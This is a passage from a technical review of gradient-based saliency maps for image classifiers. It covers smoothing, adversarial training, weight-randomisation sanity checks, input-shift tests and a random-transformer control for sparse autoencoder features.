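where C depends on the weights. The proof assumes that the gradient's length stays above some minimum. A smaller β gives a tighter bound, while for ReLU, the limit of large β, the bound is infinite. Since it is only an upper bound, it does not show that attacks on a network with large β must succeed. The evidence that curvature matters in practice comes from lowering β.

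### How much protection smoothing gives

Dombrowski and colleagues computed explanation maps for manipulated images on copies of the network that used softplus activations. As they lowered β, the original maps reappeared. This happened for all six explanation methods, and a β of about 1 worked well. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. In tests with β = 0.8 and with SmoothGrad over 10 noisy copies, the manipulated maps resembled their targets much less than before, although the changes to the images were about as large or slightly larger. Smoothing therefore makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. The two kinds of smoothing protected about equally well.

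This protection makes the explanation a less accurate description of the network. For DenseNet-121, Dombrowski and colleagues had to start their search at β = 30 because the softplus map no longer resembled the ReLU map at smaller values. A β of about 1 smooths far more. It can restore the map the user would have seen for the unaltered image, but on a network like DenseNet-121 the restored map may have little to do with the gradient of the network in use.

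Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, consider the protection insufficient and replace the gradient with a learned mask as the explanation. The mask is trained so that the network still recognises the chosen class in noisy copies of the image after they are multiplied by the mask. A penalty on the mask's total size keeps it sparse, and another term discourages masks that leave evidence for the class outside the masked area. The authors find that a smaller mask is more stable across neighbouring images, but that the network classifies the masked images less accurately.

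When an attacker had altered an image to cause a wrong prediction, their masks recovered the original class far more often than SmoothGrad or integrated gradients did. This is useful for finding the object in the photograph, which is a different task from explaining why the network misclassified the altered image.

### Robust training as a remedy

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the map. Each training step searches for a small change to the image that increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image. Researchers have noticed that the saliency maps of such networks look sharper and concentrate on the object.

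Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) offer a geometric reason in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. They argue that a classifier's explanation should describe the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. The relevant direction is the boundary's normal, which is perpendicular to it.

A ReLU network's gradient can miss this direction. Suppose the small network predicts one class when its output is above 0 and another class otherwise. At (0.65, 0.7), the gradient is (2, 2). But the nearest boundary point, (0.575, 0.475), is on the other side of the line x1 = x2, and the normal there points along (1, 3). If the gradient can change by at most λ per unit of distance, it differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary point by at most λ times the distance to that point. A smoothly varying gradient is therefore a good guide to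 the boundary.

To test this, Wang and colleagues compared the gradient at each of 1,500 ImageNet images with the gradient at the closest boundary point that several attack algorithms could find. The average distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet50, 0.41 for one trained against changes of length up to 3, and 1.61 to 2.25 for two networks trained with per-pixel limits. Robust training tends to shorten gradients, which brings them closer together unless they are first rescaled, so part of the drop may reflect length rather than direction.

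Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the attribution fell inside a box drawn around the object. For the plain gradient, the share rose from 0.47 in the ordinary network to 0.60 in the robust one. For integrated gradients with the nearest boundary point as the baseline, it rose from 0.54 to 0.74. The gradient at the boundary point alone gave 0.47 in the ordinary network, no better than the gradient at the image. This weakens the case that a single boundary normal is the right explanation, and Wang and colleagues conclude that an explanation has to combine several nearby boundaries. They also concede that the boxes are an imperfect standard, because a network that relies on the background should have attribution outside the box.

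Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, find that adversarial training does not improve every aspect of the saliency map. They compared ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks that also blur the feature maps after an early layer. The table gives their results for plain gradients on CIFAR-10.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
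|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Sparsity of the map (higher is sparser) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Change in the map relative to change in the output (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Faithfulness in a pixel-removal test (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Under random noise, the maps of the adversarially trained networks changed less than those of ordinary networks, and blurring reduced the change further. But the ratio of map change to output change, in the fourth row, got worse. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as instability, since the map can change while the output hardly does. However, robust training also makes the output change less, which by itself raises the ratio, so a higher ratio is consistent with the maps being more stable under noise.

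The loss of accuracy is a more serious drawback. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%, and to 66.6% with blurring.

People still preferred the new maps. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether a map made them trust the classification. The average was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with blurring. The students therefore placed more trust in networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate on the study's datasets. Because the ratings measure how convincing a map looks, they don't show whether it is correct.

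### Measuring what smoothing removes

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the grain in a saliency map is a property of the network. They split the map into waves, from broad patches (low frequency) to sharp changes between neighbouring pixels (high frequency). The expected frequency is the average of these frequencies, weighted by the power at each one, so a grainy map has a high expected frequency.

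They link this grain to sharp changes in the network's output, under the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and that the network behaves like a certain kernel method, a simpler type of model for which such results are easier to prove. SmoothGrad then lowers the expected frequency by describing a smoother stand-in for the network. The explanation gap measures the cost:

explanation gap = squared distance between the gradients of the network and of the stand-in, added up over the data

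For many methods the stand-in is unknown, so the paper estimates the gap as the difference in expected frequency between the plain gradient and the method's map. The table gives results, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000, for a small convolutional network with ReLU and for one trained with softplus at β = 0.9.

| | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: estimated gap | Trained smooth: expected frequency | Trained smooth: estimated gap |
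|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

SmoothGrad makes the ReLU network's map 27% less grainy but introduces a gap, while training with softplus makes the plain gradient 48% less grainy without one. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that smoothing the network can make explanations simpler without making them less faithful.

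The gaps in the first row are zero by definition in any network, because the plain gradient has no stand-in. The zero for the smooth network therefore does not show that the smooth network's gradient explains the ReLU network, which is a different classifier.

The estimate can also be badly wrong. It relies on expected frequency, which ignores position, so if a whole map were shifted from the dog onto the grass, the estimated gap between the original and shifted maps would be zero. In the table, integrated gradients have an estimated gap of only 0.007, yet in the running example they reverse the sign of x1's score relative to gradient×input. The calculation also replaces pixel values with their ranks, whereas the gap is defined using the values. The derivation shows only that, in the kernel approximation, sharpening the network makes the gap and the estimate grow at the same rate.

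SmoothGrad needs no estimate, because its map is the gradient of its stand-in, the blurred network. One can therefore subtract this map directly from the original network's gradient. At (0.8, 0.6) with σ = 0.2, the squared distance between the original gradient, (1, 3), and the SmoothGrad map, (1.08, 2.60), is 0.16.

It is also uncertain how far the result extends to larger networks. In a pretrained ResNet-50, SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency only from 0.263 to 0.247. Vision transformers trained on ImageNette had a lower expected frequency with ReLU (0.239) than with the smooth GELU (0.248), the opposite of what the theory predicts. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training the small ImageNette networks at 60% validation accuracy to compare them at equal performance. When they removed this limit, the smoother networks ended up less accurate, so, as with robust training, the cleaner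 gradients came from weaker classifiers.

### Noise or real behaviour

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of the grain consists of meaningless local fluctuations in the derivatives. They moved an image a tiny distance in a random direction. The start and end images looked identical and had the same label, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly along the way. They also allowed that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, and that SmoothGrad might work for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures differently from others.

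It remains unclear whether the noise in gradient maps reflects what the network learned or a limitation of the method. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad to clean up its maps but describes the source of the noise as uncertain. The effect of adding noise during training is also in dispute. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that it made maps sharper, but Mehrpanah and colleagues measured a negligible effect on the high frequencies.

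Faithfulness scores have not settled whether smoothing improves explanations. Kokhlikyan and colleagues report that replacing ReLU with softplus and max pooling with LogSumExp made explanations of an Inception classifier predict output changes more accurately. However, they used at most ten images, and the replacements change the network's function as well as the explanation map, so the scores may have improved only because a smoother function is easier to describe. SmoothGrad had low fidelity scores in a 2026 comparison by Myana and colleagues.

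Specifying how much the input changes settles part of the dispute. For the zigzag function, raising x by 0.5 raises the output by 0.5, give or take 0.1. The zigzag is part of the function, but it accounts only for the 0.1, so the smoothed slope of 1 describes this change well and the slopes of 11 and −9 do not. Raising x by 0.001 usually changes the output by 0.011 or −0.009, which matches the plain gradient, whereas the smoothed slope would give 0.001.

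Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian noise, implies that SmoothGrad gives the slopes of the least-squares linear fit to the network's outputs on the noisy copies. It is therefore a sound summary of how the output responds to random changes of size σ. But it can hide the steep local slopes that an attacker would exploit or that caused a particular misclassification. The plain gradient is better for finding such weaknesses.

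### Choosing the noise level and the number of samples

Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a share of the range of pixel values and recommend 10% to 20% for ImageNet photographs. They chose this range by eye and note that the best level depends on the image. This much noise is large compared with the linear regions. In the ordinary MNIST classifier described earlier, the median distance to the nearest kink was 0.0006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.15 typically changes the input to that kink's unit by 250 times the amount needed to switch the unit.

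Noise can also push pixels out of their valid range. Half the noisy copies of a black pixel are darker than black, a value the network never saw in training. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calculates that about 12.6% of SmoothGrad's sampling falls outside the range and counts this share as noise that SmoothGrad introduces. The figure doesn't measure how much these samples distort the map.

The amount of smoothing should depend on what the map is for. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, advise little smoothing for debugging a misclassification, where the map should stay close to the network's own gradient. More smoothing suits someone who wants to learn about the data rather than the quirks of one trained network. If the user is interested in input changes of a particular size, σ should match that size. Computing the map at two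 or three values of σ shows which of its features depend on the noise level.

Taking more samples reduces only the random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. In the running example with σ = 0.2, a single sampled gradient has a standard deviation of 0.69 in each entry. With 50 samples, the error is about 0.10, so the estimate for x1 would typically fall between 0.98 and 1.18. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 4,700 samples.

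Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 samples, but a map can look stable while individual pixel values are still uncertain. A simple check is to split the samples in half and compare the two average maps. Extra samples make the estimate of the smoothed gradient more precise, but they do not bring it closer to the plain gradient.

### Agreement between training runs

Smoothing also makes the maps of separately trained networks more alike. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet50 classifiers on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared their maps for the same test images. They smoothed the maps using noise of 15% of the pixel range and 100 samples. Structural similarity measures how alike two maps look and is 1 for identical maps. Overlap is the number of pixels in both maps' top 500 divided by the number in at least one map's top 500.

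| What differs between the two networks | Similarity, plain | Similarity, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training recipe | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Architecture (ResNet50 and Swin-T, a transformer) | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |

An overlap of 0.061 means that the two maps share about 57 of their top 500 pixels, and 0.122 means about 109. Chance would give about 5. Smoothing roughly doubled the agreement, but almost four fifths of the top pixels still differed. It did not increase the similarity between Swin-T and another recent architecture, ConvNeXt-T, which stayed at 0.201 for plain gradients and fell from 0.268 to 0.242 for integrated gradients.

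Ye and Farnia also prove that their bound on the instability between training sets shrinks as σ grows, while their bound on the distance between the smoothed and plain gradients grows in proportion to σ. The second bound cannot hold for ReLU, because just above zero its gradient is 1 but its smoothed gradient can be close to 0.5, however small σ is. In their experiments on ReLU networks, the distance between the two gradients still grew consistently with σ.

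Averaging the maps of many networks, as Woerl and colleagues recommend, removes the randomness of training more directly than SmoothGrad does, but it requires training all those networks. Because SmoothGrad passes every noisy copy of the input through a single network, any peculiarity of that network that extends over distances larger than σ remains in the map.

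## Testing saliency maps with randomised weights and harmless changes

Smoothing and robust training produce cleaner maps, but a clean map may not depend on what the network has learned, and a viewer cannot tell whether it does just by looking. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that when a map highlights an unexpected area, a viewer cannot tell whether the network relies on that area or the explanation method has failed. A plausible map can also mislead, because a faulty method can highlight the object even when the network relies on the background.

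Researchers test saliency maps by changing the network and checking how the map responds. If they erase what the network has learned by randomising its weights, the map should change. If they alter a detail that doesn't affect the predictions, such as the number that represents black, the map should stay the same.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two randomisation tests. One of them destroys the learned weights in a cascade:

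1. Compute the map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and recompute the map.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained, with similar results. In the other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network to more than 95% accuracy on them. Such a network can only memorise its training images, so it does no better than chance on new ones. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

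Their main measure of similarity is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels' scores. They computed it for both signed scores and absolute values. They also used structural similarity, which depends partly on contrast, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. They ran the tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 stages, and on small convolutional and fully connected networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

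| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| GradCAM | Changes | Changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Gradient×input, integrated gradients | Signed ranks lose all correlation, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the digit remains visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still covers most of the digit |

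Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps are sharp, and many people once preferred them to plain gradients. Adebayo and colleagues applied it to an X-ray of a hand, using one network trained to estimate the patient's age and another with entirely random weights. The two maps were almost indistinguishable. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies this map by GradCAM's coarse one, also failed the weight-randomisation test.

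Whether a method passes depends partly on how the similarity between maps is measured. By structural similarity, GradCAM's maps for Inception stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did, although Adebayo and colleagues count GradCAM among the methods that pass.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

At (0.8, 0.6) in the small network, the gradient that reaches the difference unit is −1. Guided backpropagation discards this negative gradient and returns (2, 2) instead of the true gradient (1, 3). Changing the unit's outgoing weight from −1 to −5 changes the true gradient to (−3, 7), but guided backpropagation still returns (2, 2).

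This explains why the method misses some changes in the weights, but not why its maps resemble the image. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain the resemblance for a randomly weighted network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer. This network applies many filters to each small patch of the image.

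1. A unit is on only if its filter points partly in the direction of the patch. Averaged over the units that are on, the filters' other components cancel, which leaves a vector in the direction of the patch.
2. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies each of these filters by its output weight. Half of these weights are negative, so the patch cancels too and only noise remains.
3. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative output weights. Nothing cancels the patch any more, so it reappears in the map.
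4. The same happens for every patch, and together the patches redraw the image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

The recovery is accurate when there are enough filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,000 filters keep the error below 0.1 when each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. Their argument extends to deep random networks, but training changes the distribution of the weights, so they rely mainly on experiments for trained networks. When they tested a trained VGG-16 on a photograph of a tabby cat, explaining a different class changed the plain gradient greatly but left the guided map almost the same.

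Even in an untrained network, the plain gradient can trace the edges in an image. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a single 3 × 3 filter followed by ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to nearby active units. In an evenly lit area, these units are all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, only some are active, so the gradient changes. The edges in the map therefore mark where the pattern of active units changes, which also happens in an untrained network.

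### Rules that keep only positive evidence

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that many other methods with a modified backward pass fail in a similar way. In a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation, each unit divides its relevance (its share of the class score) among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. This rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries, so the whole backward pass is a product of such matrices.

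Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction. The starting vector then affects only the length of the result, and normalising the map for display removes that effect.

A network with two units per layer is enough to show the convergence. Suppose that at every layer the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first unit below and 60% to the second.

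| Layers passed | All relevance starts at the first unit | All relevance starts at the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers, the result hardly depends on where the relevance started. Each non-negative matrix mixes the columns of the product so far, and every mixture lies inside the cone those columns span, so the cone keeps shrinking. Negative entries allow the result to leave the cone. Replacing the 40% with −40% leaves the two results almost at right angles even after five layers. Gradients have both positive and negative entries, so the theorem does not apply to them.

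Sixt and colleagues tested a small CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 images each. They randomised weights, and also replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with random vectors to check whether the maps still pointed in the same direction. The methods that failed include deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation, the common forms of layer-wise relevance propagation that favour positive contributions, and RectGrad, which Kim and colleagues proposed to remove noise. For one photograph, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. The form of relevance propagation that equals gradient×input does not have this problem.

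DeepLIFT was the only modified method to pass. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers because a filter combines only neighbouring positions.

The same problem has appeared in a new method. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) split a trained ReLU network into two networks with only non-negative weights. The difference between their outputs is the original network's output. The split uses the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. SplitLRP applies relevance propagation to the pair, and SplitCAM multiplies the pair's activations by modified gradients. To test both, Zimmermann and Loho randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps before and after.

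| Method | Rank correlation | Similarity of edge directions | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.999–1.000 | 0.994–0.998 | 0.45–0.56 |
| Deconvolution | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.48 |
| SplitCAM, six versions | 0.10–0.73 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.15–0.32 |
| Gradient×input | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Plain gradient | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation, keeps positive gradients whether or not the unit is on. When the layers were randomised, SplitLRP changed as little as deconvolution did. Its structural similarity fell but its pixels stayed in the same order, so randomisation altered only the contrast of the map. SplitCAM did better, but Zimmermann and Loho overstate its advantage in saying its similarities are lower than those of all the older methods, because gradient×input has a lower rank correlation than any version of SplitCAM.

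The theorem of Sixt and colleagues offers a more direct explanation of SplitLRP's failure than the one Zimmermann and Loho give. SplitLRP shares out relevance in proportion to non-negative weights and activations, and rules of that kind converge. Zimmermann and Loho blame the very large gradients that non-negative weights produce, but SplitLRP rescales relevance at every layer so that the total stays constant.

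A map can fail this test and still do well on others. When Zimmermann and Loho removed pixels in order of their SplitLRP scores at an early layer, the class score fell further (2.29 on their measure) than with integrated gradients (1.85) or a random order (1.59). Removing the object lowers the score of the correct class even if the map would have marked the same pixels for any other class. Such a map helps locate the object, but it does not explain why the network chose one class over another.

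*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends modified backward passes by interpreting their maps as showing which input information a decision uses, rather than as scoring each input. It adds that these methods have helped to reveal spurious correlations. But a map that stays the same when the upper layers are randomised cannot show how those layers use the information.

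### Objections to the verdicts

Adebayo and colleagues' mixed result for integrated gradients depends largely on how one treats signs. In *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly responded to an earlier, shorter paper by the same group. They attribute the apparent similarity between the trained and random networks' scores to ignoring signs and including pixels that score zero only because they equal the baseline. When they corrected both, the scores were uncorrelated.

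The effect can be large. Suppose 80% of an image is black, as in a typical handwritten digit, the baseline is also black, and the remaining pixels have positive and negative scores that are unrelated in the two networks. The rank correlation of the signed scores is 0, but the rank correlation of their absolute values is about 0.98 because the black pixels share the lowest rank in both maps.

Signs also prevent a comparison between Zimmermann and Loho's rank correlations of 0.42 for the plain gradient and 0.08 for gradient×input. They ran the plain gradient with the default settings of the software library Captum, which returns absolute values, while gradient×input keeps the sign.

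Kokhlikyan and colleagues traced the object's outline in integrated gradients maps to one factor, the difference between the input and the baseline, which is itself a picture of the object. Without this factor, the maps of an Inception network looked random after three stages of randomisation, and their structural similarity to the original maps was about half as high as with it. For a text classifier built on BERT, randomisation changed the maps with or without the factor. A word's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding, so positive and negative contributions cancel and little of the input's structure remains.

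The outline is not an error, since pixels that equal the baseline rightly score zero, but it misleads viewers who take it to mean that the network has learned to recognise the object. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise comparing the maps with and without the factor.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the choice of task can produce the similarity. On MNIST, all the information lies in the strokes of the digit. A network that memorises shuffled labels has to use the strokes too, so correct maps for this network and for one trained on the true labels may both highlight them. They designed simple tasks and found that some of the original conclusions may reflect the choice of task more than the saliency methods.

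Randomising from the top also leaves more of the network intact than it seems to, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. The lower layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the image, and strong activations tend to affect the output strongly whatever the weights above them. At (0.8, 0.6), the sum unit outputs 0.4 and the difference unit 0.2. If both output weights are drawn at random from the same zero-centred Gaussian distribution, the sum unit makes the larger contribution 70% of the time. A faithful explanation of the randomised network should then usually rank the sum unit first, as before randomisation.

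Guided backpropagation and SplitLRP fail the randomisation test even allowing for this objection. Some similarity after randomisation is legitimate, but a map should still depend on the signs and the class, and the maps from these two methods hardly change.

### Why a noisy map passes

Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their similarity measures by comparing the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on all four. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore get a perfect result on the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues raise the same objection and conclude that the test should not be used to rank methods.

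The objection applies to the gradients of networks with many kinks, even though these gradients are exact. Near a kink, a tiny change in a weight can change the gradient abruptly. At (0.8, 0.7999), both units of the small network are on, and the gradient is (1, 3). Lowering the difference unit's weight on x1 from 1 to 0.999 turns that unit off and changes the gradient to (2, 2), while the output rises by only 0.0001. In a network with thousands of kinks near the input, the map can change almost completely while what the network computes barely changes.

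The plain gradient passes the test, but this is weak evidence that its maps are informative. Nie and colleagues prove that the gradient of their random network is close to Gaussian noise, and almost any map has zero correlation with noise. Woerl and colleagues also found very different maps in separately trained networks, so most of the possible drop in similarity occurs without destroying anything the network has learned.

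One can check whether a saliency map is sensitive to any change in the weights by adding noise small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged. If the maps before and after have a similarity of 0.9, and full randomisation lowers it to 0, the map depends on something that the small noise preserved. If the small noise already lowers the similarity to 0.1, the drop to 0 is hardly informative.

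Randomisation can also make a network rougher. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how badly integrated gradients predicted changes in an Inception network's output. The squared error rose from 2.8 to more than 12 million after they randomised the output layer and the two groups of layers below it. Larger outputs may account for part of the rise, since squaring magnifies their effect, and the authors note that the rise depends on how the random weights are drawn. But they also attribute it to noisier gradients. A map can therefore change both because the network has lost what it learned and because it has become rougher.

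This ambiguity affects current uses of the test. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) randomised ten randomly chosen layers in networks trained on pet photographs. They scored each explanation method by one minus the absolute correlation between its maps before and after randomisation, so a higher score means more dependence on the weights. ResNet-101 scored higher than ResNet-18 for every method except GradCAM, and DenseNet-201 scored higher than DenseNet-121 for all five methods.

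This result may be surprising, because ten layers are a much smaller share of ResNet-101 than of ResNet-18. It is consistent with gradients becoming more fragile with depth, but the test cannot distinguish that from a stronger dependence on learned features. The deeper networks' maps were generally no better at locating the object or the diseased area. The largest network had a significantly better localisation score in only 11 of 90 comparisons between networks of different sizes.

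Cedro and Chlebus also shuffled the pixels of each image, which should change the map because it destroys the picture. For most of the gradient-based methods, the map changed only slightly. A method's score for dependence on the weights therefore did not guarantee that its map would depend strongly on the content of the image.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two revised versions of the weight test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first averages over noisy copies of the input to reduce the influence of noise on the comparison. The second needs less computation. It randomises the whole network at once and measures whether the map becomes more complex, rather than comparing the maps pixel by pixel. This relies on the assumption that a network without learned structure should have a more disordered map.

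A method that always returns noise scores poorly on the version that needs less computation, because its maps are as disordered before randomisation as after. But if a trained network's true gradient is rough, its gradient maps will also show little increase in disorder, even though the gradient describes the network exactly. The averaging version tests the map of a smoothed network, so it has the same limits as SmoothGrad. Neither version replaces checking the gradient's predictions against the effects of actual changes to the input.

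### Shifting the inputs

The reverse test changes the network and its inputs in a way that cancels out. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, took a fully connected MNIST classifier that stores black as 0 and white as 1. They made a second network for images with black stored as −1 and white as 0. Its weights are the same, and its first-layer biases compensate for the shift:

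new bias = old bias − (weights)·(shift)

Every unit then receives the same pre-activation as before, so the two networks produce the same output and gradient for every image. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should also give them the same map.

In the small network, subtracting 1 from both inputs leaves the output unchanged if the sum unit's bias rises from −1 to 1 and the difference unit's bias stays 0. The input (0.8, 0.6) becomes (−0.2, −0.4), and the output is still 0.6.

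| Method | Original inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Gradient×input | (0.8, 1.8) | (−0.2, −1.2) |
| Integrated gradients from the zero vector | (−0.34, 0.94) | (−0.2, −1.2) |
| Integrated gradients from black | (−0.34, 0.94) | (−0.34, 0.94) |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed, while gradient×input and integrated gradients from the zero vector failed. SmoothGrad got the same result as the method whose maps it averaged. A method can pass this test while ignoring much of the network, as guided backpropagation does.

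They then chose a shift that would make gradient×input show a picture of their choice, a drawing of a cat. Dividing the desired scores by the gradient gives the input values that would produce them, and subtracting the actual image gives the shift. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient×input and in those from integrated gradients with either a zero or a uniform black baseline. Unlike attacks that search for an altered image, this one leaves the gradient unchanged and exploits only the method's use of the input values.

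Integrated gradients fails this test when the baseline stays fixed while the data shift. The zero vector then no longer represents a black image. In the version with the cat, black for the second network is the shift itself, which no uniform baseline matches. If the baseline shifts with the data, every point on the path has the same gradient as before, so the scores stay the same. Gradient×input cannot be adjusted this way. Many image classifiers take pixels with the average colour subtracted, so zero represents the average colour rather than black.

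Unlike a shift, a change of units alters the gradient but not gradient×input. Storing x1 in hundredths, so that 0.8 becomes 80, and dividing its weights by 100 leaves the output the same. The gradient changes from (1, 3) to (0.01, 3), but gradient×input is still (0.8, 1.8). The gradient's dependence on units matters more for tables that mix ages, incomes and blood values than for pixels that share one scale.

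### Changing the logits but not the probabilities

A network's class scores contain a part that has no effect on its predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret, who proposed reporting the biases along with the gradient, describe the consequences in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2021). Softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j)

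Adding the same function g(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of every score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

Suppose the small network's output is the score for class A, and class B always scores 0. At (0.8, 0.6), the probability of A is 65%. Adding 5x1 − 3x2 to both scores does not change the probability of A at any input, but it changes the gradient of A's score at this point from (1, 3) to (6, 0). The map now gives x2 no importance, although x2 affects the probability three times as strongly as x1.

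The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine g. The starting weights, the architecture and penalties on large weights still influence g, so an ordinary network's gradient is not arbitrary in practice, but part of it may be unrelated to the choice between classes.

Subtracting one class's score from another's removes g. In the example, the gradient of A's score minus B's is (1, 3) with or without g. The subtraction requires choosing a second class to compare against, as in "gazelle rather than antelope", which usually also makes the question clearer. The gradient of the logarithm of a class's probability is also unaffected by g, but it shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1.

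Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why ordinary gradients show recognisable objects when training does not require it. They suggest that a class score also acts as a rough model of what images of that class look like. When they trained networks to make this implicit model match the data more closely, the gradient maps became more structured and explained the networks better. Making the match worse had the opposite effect. A recognisable object in the map may therefore partly reflect what the network has learned about how the images look, and not only what it uses to separate the classes. The weight test would not distinguish between the two, because both are stored in the weights.

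### Random networks as a control for internal features

Randomised weights can also serve as a control for the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. They then had a language model describe each feature, and automatically scored how well the description predicted when the feature was active. Across layers and model sizes, these scores and the usual measures of autoencoder quality were similar for random and trained transformers.

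One possible reason resembles the explanation for guided backpropagation. Text has a great deal of structure before any network processes it, since some words are common, others are rare, and many occur in only a few contexts. A random transformer preserves much of this structure, and the autoencoder can recover it. A feature that responds to only one word may be easy to describe without reflecting anything the transformer has learned.

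Trained transformers may still have learned features despite this result, since two sets of features can be equally easy to describe but differ in content. However, a good description does not show that a feature is part of the trained model's computation. Repeating the analysis on a copy of the model with randomised weights gives a baseline for the description scores, and intervening on the feature shows whether it affects the output.

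## Estimating the effect of internal components by attribution patching

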